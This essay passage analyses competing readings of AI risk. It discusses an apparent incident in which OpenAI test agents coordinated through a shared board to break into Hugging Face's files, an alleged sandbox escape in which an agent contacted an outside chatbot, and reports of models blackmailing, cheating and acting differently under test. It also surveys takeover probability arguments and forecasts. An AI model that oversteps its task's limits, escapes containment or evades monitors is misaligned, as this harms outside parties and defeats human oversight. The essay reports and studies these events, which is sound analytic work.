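Someone worried about complexity would look first at how ordinary each cause was. Engineers often share a service between programs, large tests usually contain some faulty questions, and persistence is useful in an agent with a hard problem. Together, these causes produced a result that OpenAI hadn't foreseen, much as in Perrow's normal accidents. OpenAI found that an agent was more likely to use the message board the longer it was allowed to work.

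The attack also spread in a cascade. On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents active on the board were taking part. After one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, the share rose to over 90 per cent within hours. Each agent could now use what any of the others discovered, though none had become more capable individually.

Even afterwards, people struggled to understand what had happened. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, and their analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages that were also hard to follow. The main events had taken less than a week. Nobody could have supervised them by reading everything as it happened, and a company that has another model do the reading has to trust that model.

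This reading explains the missed warnings well. It is also troubling, because staff let the run continue even though conditions for intervening were unusually good. The agents were on OpenAI's own computers, and stopping a test disrupts almost nothing compared with stopping a hospital's software.

However, complexity can become an excuse. The staff who investigated on 27 June found that agents were exchanging messages through the internal service, then advised that the run could continue. They understood at least part of the problem and made a poor decision. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the gaps in monitoring and governance. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports that California's attorney general goes further, arguing that the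 attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment with too little supervision. If he is right, the main problem was carelessness, and ordinary care might have prevented the attack.

The complexity reading also does little to explain why agents joined the attack even though they described it as out of scope. Better barriers would have contained them without making them less inclined to join such an attack. The failure also reached only a few outside services and caused no chain of breakdowns in the organisations that depend on Hugging Face.

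### Whether fear of doom weakens ordinary security

Korman thinks that the people who warn of extinction have made such break-ins more likely. They imagine a superintelligence clever enough to get round any security control, which would leave alignment as the only hope. Korman infers that people who believe this will see little point in ordinary security. He quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who wrote in August that anyone who hopes to contain these systems through human ingenuity is "going to have a bad time".

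Cal Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he writes that his sources have increasingly persuaded him that AI companies' futurist beliefs drive much of their irresponsible behaviour. He regards the Hugging Face attack as typical of the harm we should expect, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and thinks it entirely avoidable.

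OpenAI's report offers some support for this. The company had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on staff using AI to write code, and much less on research tests like this one. Giving many programs the same credentials is also a mistake that security engineers have warned about for decades, and fixing it doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

But Korman's inference doesn't follow. Someone can believe that nothing will contain a future superintelligence and still want strong containment for today's models, which are not superintelligent. Roon was writing about the long run. Also, not all the people Korman criticises rely on alignment. He quotes Nate Soares, but Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a halt, which would leave fewer dangerous models to contain.

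Korman also needs to show that fear of doom caused the neglect. Haste would explain it too, since a company racing its rivals has less time to check its test environment. One way to find out would be to compare security spending and incidents at laboratories whose leaders fear extinction with those at laboratories whose leaders don't, allowing for how capable their models are, but Korman doesn't do this.

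The attack also suggests that alignment and security can't replace each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company at first saw mainly a security problem, and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies when their tasks were hard. Either better barriers or agents that respected the limits of their task would have prevented the attack, so a company that neglected one would be relying entirely on the other.

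### What each reading predicts

All three readings were to some extent fitted to the July attack after it happened, so later incidents are a fairer test of them.

| Reading | What it leads us to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | More capable agents get round stronger barriers, and start to hide from people and resist shutdown | Better models break out less often even where barriers are weak |
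| Dismissal | Break-ins become rare and minor once companies run their tests competently | Serious break-ins from well-designed tests, or with normal safeguards on |
| Complexity | New failures appear where nobody checked, and people see warnings but act too late | Companies quickly stop unfamiliar failures even as they run many more agents |

California alleges that in a later incident, on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until people intervened. In its August report, OpenAI had said that staff who received a severe alert should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

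If the allegation is true, it fits the complexity reading best, because the alarm worked but the response was slow. Kaplan's view has more trouble explaining it, since OpenAI had every reason to be careful by then. He could reply that the company was still incompetent, but if every new break-in counts as incompetence, no incident could prove him wrong. The takeover reading also predicts an escape through stronger barriers, although contacting a chatbot is a minor act for an escaped agent, and the allegation includes no attempt to hide or resist being stopped.

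A fuller investigation could do more than another list of incidents to help decide between the readings. OpenAI's terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine both questions and check whether a developer's remedies address the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Kaplan's comparison with a faulty product would look much too mild if the agents proved willing to hurt people to pass a test, while the takeover reading would be somewhat weaker if they reliably stopped well short of that.

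## How plausible each side thinks a catastrophe is

People who agree about what happened in July can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Huang puts the chance of extinction at zero, while one OpenAI researcher reportedly puts it at 70 per cent. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but some exists because people are estimating different events over different periods. They also use different methods. A few multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, others extend a yearly risk over decades, and many simply state a number.

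### Carlsmith's six steps to a takeover

The best-known calculation of the probability of an AI takeover is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He divides the path to a takeover into steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

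| What happens by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
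| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single machine that conquers the world, since many systems could collectively take power. It also allows for people noticing problems and reacting, so critics who raise that possibility may think his figures are too high, but they haven't found a missing step. He gives the third step only 40 per cent partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He is cautious about the fifth because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human power.

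Someone who now considers the first two steps certain and keeps the other estimates unchanged gets about 10 per cent. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers can build safe systems, whether they will deploy unsafe ones, and whether people can contain the damage. Pinker's doubts about machines with a will to power apply mostly to the third and fourth steps, and the obstacles to a takeover that Dean Ball describes apply mostly to the fifth.

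### Why a long chain can mislead

Pinker distrusts this way of reasoning. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, he complains that people who fear AI add one dubious assumption to another, and that each link "exponentiates our ignorance". The arithmetic partly supports him. If six steps each have an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, so someone who finds each step that likely should still think the conclusion unlikely. At 50 per cent each, the chance is only 1.6 per cent.

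But not knowing whether a step will happen doesn't make it improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky warns of the opposite mistake, which he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so a critic can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument into enough steps. In response, Carlsmith repeats his calculation with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. He again gets about 5 per cent, though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

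The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance if alignment is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy, and that hard and easy are equally likely. Each step considered alone then has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6 per cent. But the chance of all six happening is about half of 0.9⁶, or 27 per cent. Carlsmith tries to avoid this error by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. This is difficult to do properly, because it means imagining, for example, a world in which companies have already deployed machines that did $1 trillion of damage.

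A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1.6 per cent chance, the chance of that outcome would be about 15 per cent. Carlsmith similarly calls his figure a lower bound, because AI could seize power without all six of his premises being true. Real routes aren't independent, though, because they all require somebody to build a powerful enough system. The total probability can't exceed the probability that somebody does.

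The probabilities are also very uncertain. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he says that even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this large, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3 per cent. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent. The risk is then probably only 1 per cent, but its average is 5.9 per cent. Bates is right that the average hides this difference, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs it, because it includes the less likely case in which prevention matters most.

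### A small risk repeated every year

A takeover either happens or doesn't, so breaking it into a chain of steps is a reasonable way to estimate its probability. For harm that builds up through many accidents, it seems more natural to estimate the risk per year. A risk that looks negligible in any one year can be serious over a working life. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent gives about 5 per cent over 50 years, and 0.5 per cent gives about 22 per cent.

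The formula's weak point is its assumption that the yearly risk stays constant. Companies may connect their systems more tightly each year, which would raise the risk, or regulators may learn from accidents and lower it. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and grows by a twentieth each year, the total over 50 years is about 19 per cent. If it shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total is only about 2 per cent. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is incompatible with a constant risk, because she expects each harm to weaken society's resistance to the next. Gradual disempowerment fits the formula even less well, since people could lose their influence without a catastrophe occurring in any particular year.

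We can't infer the rate from experience so far either. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe. If the true risk were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of four such years in a row would still be about 98 per cent.

### Numbers from people who know the field

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is for human extinction within the next decade. Many other estimates give no time frame. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) takes Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 50 per cent from a list on Wikipedia and gives no time frame for it. In a BBC interview in December 2024, Hinton himself gave 10 to 20 per cent over three decades. Pinker notes that Scott Alexander has put the chance of extinction at one in five and at one in three, also without a time frame. The lower figure comes from Alexander's essay of June 2026.

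The table's estimates by Marcus Williams and Geoffrey Irving come from the notes to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Neel Nanda's comes from SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article about interviews that Palisade Research filmed with current and former AI lab staff.

| Person | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
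|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction after loss of control | None stated | 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, December 2024 | Extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| Scott Alexander | Extinction | None stated | 20–33% |
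| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
| Jerry Kaplan | Extinction | None stated | No figure; compares it to aliens landing |

Williams's figure looks the most alarming, but it assumes that nobody regulates AI or slows it down, so he could give a much lower figure for the world he expects. Kaplan doesn't completely rule out extinction. He told Mounk that AI systems can be dangerous and "do a lot of damage", so his low estimate applies only to extinction.

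Nanda's estimate is interesting because he is evidently willing to reject weak evidence for a danger he takes seriously. He helped show that confusing instructions could explain the results of one dramatic shutdown experiment. But Palisade admits that its interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, many work on safety, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

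Some warnings give no probability. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One reader may take this to mean 1 per cent and another 30 per cent.

### What surveys of researchers can tell us

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance, which Alexander cites, was 51 per cent across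 three versions of the question, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. The main question set no deadline, so respondents could include a catastrophe they expected as late as 2300.

A year earlier the median had been 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Answers varied widely, with the middle 90 per cent running from 0 to 70 per cent. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents in that round put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on how the question was worded.

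Wording had an even larger effect on a related question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same event. In the 2023 round the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, so we shouldn't read much into the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

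Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. The survey also probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. Who takes part can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI gave an average of 50.5 per cent in answer to a similar question. People who choose to attend such an event are a very unusual sample.

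A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about a harm they consider almost certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information, compared with 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern.

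Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a more recent survey, from October 2026, of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. About 30 per cent said it was very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent said it was somewhat plausible. The sample is small, and a "major risk" could mean anything from a large cyberattack to extinction.

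Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The more expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement shouldn't count as 241 extra opinions.

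### Forecasters who failed to persuade each other

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament lasting several months to find out whether informed people could settle by argument how likely an AI catastrophe is. It included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

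The institute then brought together 22 people from the two extremes for its 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other after long discussion. They also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers ought to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

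This suggests that the disagreement comes more from general expectations about how the world changes than from particular facts about AI. Sceptics tend to expect slow change and successful adaptation, so a single alarming test doesn't worry them much. The groups were closer on a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics put the chance of these at 30 per cent and the concerned group at 40.

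Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer round of forecasts, from May and June 2026, on a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The table gives the median expert's forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

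| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about how fast AI will progress. But even an expert who is certain that progress will be rapid gives only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, far below what Coxon's warning implies. Killing a tenth of humanity would also not be extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even the death of billions would fall short of extinction, so anyone who predicts extinction must also explain what would kill the survivors.

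Forecasters think smaller disasters are much more likely. The institute also asked about the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put this at 62 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 70 per cent, despite that group's scepticism about extinction. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which is close to what people worried about complexity fear.

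The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were far more pessimistic. In this Delphi study, they answered the same questions over several rounds and judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. With practical safeguards, the number fell to five. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that half of the chance of their smaller event fell before 2035, which implies only about a 31 per cent chance by then. The two results are hard to reconcile, even though the 18 risks overlap and some, such as unemployment, could cause losses without a single event.

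The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It describes wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is, and judges that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for one.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways:

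1. *Past cases.* An insurer estimates a driver's risk from similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
2. *A reliable theory.* Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics, but AI depends on technical progress and politics, for which no such theory exists.
3. *Personal judgement.* We may trust a forecaster with a good record, but success at predicting elections tells us little about predicting extinction.

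We also can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate very small risks. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An event whose true chance is one in a million almost certainly won't happen, and the penalty for having given it 1 per cent is then only 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never forecasts below 1 per cent. They calculate that we would need about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores which is better.

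Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Carlsmith acknowledges the same problem in his own case, since most of the people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for concern about it. People also disagree about which estimates count as optimistic. Lina Khan, then head of the FTC, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that description for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

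Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that forecasts make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI's progress. This is a good reason to publish forecasts about the next five years, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of technical and economic milestones. It is a weaker defence of forecasts of extinction by 2100, because nobody would be alive to check one that came true, and most of today's forecasters will have died before one could be proved wrong.

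Aryeh Englander makes a more damaging reply in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's publication, formerly called AI Snake Oil. He argues that the uncertainty applies in both directions. Their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk is also a judgement about the size of the risk. They answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, but a government that allows a dangerous technology also exposes people to a risk they haven't agreed to.

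Their own advice is to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that these policies should also do good if the risk is high. Mandatory incident reports meet both conditions, though they might be far too little if the danger is great. A ban on training larger models would help most if the risk is high but could do a lot of harm if it isn't, so anyone deciding on a ban needs at least a rough idea of the probability. The objection therefore holds against policies that depend on fine distinctions, such as whether the risk is 5 or 10 per cent, but governments still have to judge roughly how large the risk is.

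### Whether doom stories can be proved wrong

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI strange goals that nobody intended. Barnett and colleagues say this theory makes no testable prediction about today's systems. They founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute.

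Barnett and colleagues object particularly to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its real goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly, yet they count it as support for their case when a model blackmails someone or cheats. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in biscuits of planning to poison everyone. They add that blackmail, cheating and flattery are familiar human faults, and so are poor evidence of alien drives.

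The complaint about evidence is sound. If finding blackmail in a test should raise our estimate of the danger, then finding none should lower it, though perhaps only slightly if a clever model could behave well on purpose.

Barnett and colleagues also deny that people will have only one chance to get alignment right. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off but far too weak to take over the world. They expect AI to spend a long time in a similar position, during which developers can find and correct faults. They note that OpenAI's models became much more obedient this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5. How reassuring this is depends on how long that period lasts and whether methods that work on weak systems still work on strong ones.

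Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum offered two replies. The first is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce it in weaker ones, critics dismiss the test as artificial. The second is that an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish human with superhuman abilities would be frightening enough. The second reply still supports the fear of a takeover, but it gives up part of Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

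The takeover argument is easier to test in pieces. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to separate claims, such as that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that some will seek power to achieve them. Researchers can look for each of these in existing models. For example, Claude Opus 4 behaved differently in supposed tests than in supposedly real situations, which is relevant to the first claim. Researchers can't safely test the argument's final claim, that such a system would permanently defeat humanity. Coxon's version will be simpler to test because he gave a date, the end of the decade.

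### Whether the complexity concern is easier to test

The complexity concern is considerably easier to test than the takeover scenario because much of it is about things people can already measure. Investigators can count how many hospitals share an AI supplier, time how long engineers take to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and run a drill in which staff work without the software. The smaller disaster that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance would also leave nearly everyone alive to investigate it.

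A record of minor AI failures is useful evidence about the next minor failure but much weaker evidence about a national one. Astronomers can use small asteroids to make estimates about large ones because both obey the same physics, which doesn't change from one decade to the next. Companies, however, change their AI systems and the connections between them every month. Accidents can also stay small for years and then become much larger after one more small change, as the calculation of cascades showed.

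The concern about complexity can also become impossible to disprove, if people count every accident as a sign of dangerous complexity and every year without one as a sign of false confidence. People who hold it can avoid this by saying in advance which systems they expect to fail, how far the failure would spread, and by when. The longest-term versions would still be as hard to test as predictions of an AI takeover. Nobody can check whether a collapse would be permanent without waiting for one, and there is no sound basis for estimating how likely that is.

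People who hold these positions therefore differ in what they fear as much as in how likely they think it is. The last two columns of the table below give evidence that should make a catastrophe seem more or less plausible to each group.

| Position | Feared outcome | Mechanism | Estimate | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover scenario | Extinction or permanent loss of control | AI systems with unintended goals seek power and resist correction | Carlsmith: over 10% by 2070; Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | Models gather resources or evade monitors in ordinary use; AI improves itself with little human help | More capable models keep within their limits, and researchers can confirm why by examining them |
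| Dismissal | Faulty products, misuse, and rules written for imaginary dangers | People build, test or use AI badly | Huang: zero; Kaplan: no figure, but very low | Serious harm from well-tested AI that nobody misused | Incidents stay small and end after routine repairs |
| Complexity concern | A national catastrophe, such as a long failure of power and hospitals | Closely connected systems that few people understand fail together | None for a national catastrophe; Forecasting Research Institute's median expert: 62% by 2050 for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | More shared suppliers, slower repairs, and near misses that spread further | Drills in which services run well without AI; failures that stay local as use grows |
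| Gradual scenario | Permanent loss of human influence, or a collapse without recovery | Harms build up faster than people repair them, or institutions stop needing people | None with a sound basis | Workers' share of income falls, AI makes more major decisions, and reforms keep failing | These measures hold steady while AI improves, and courts and voters correct harms within a few years |
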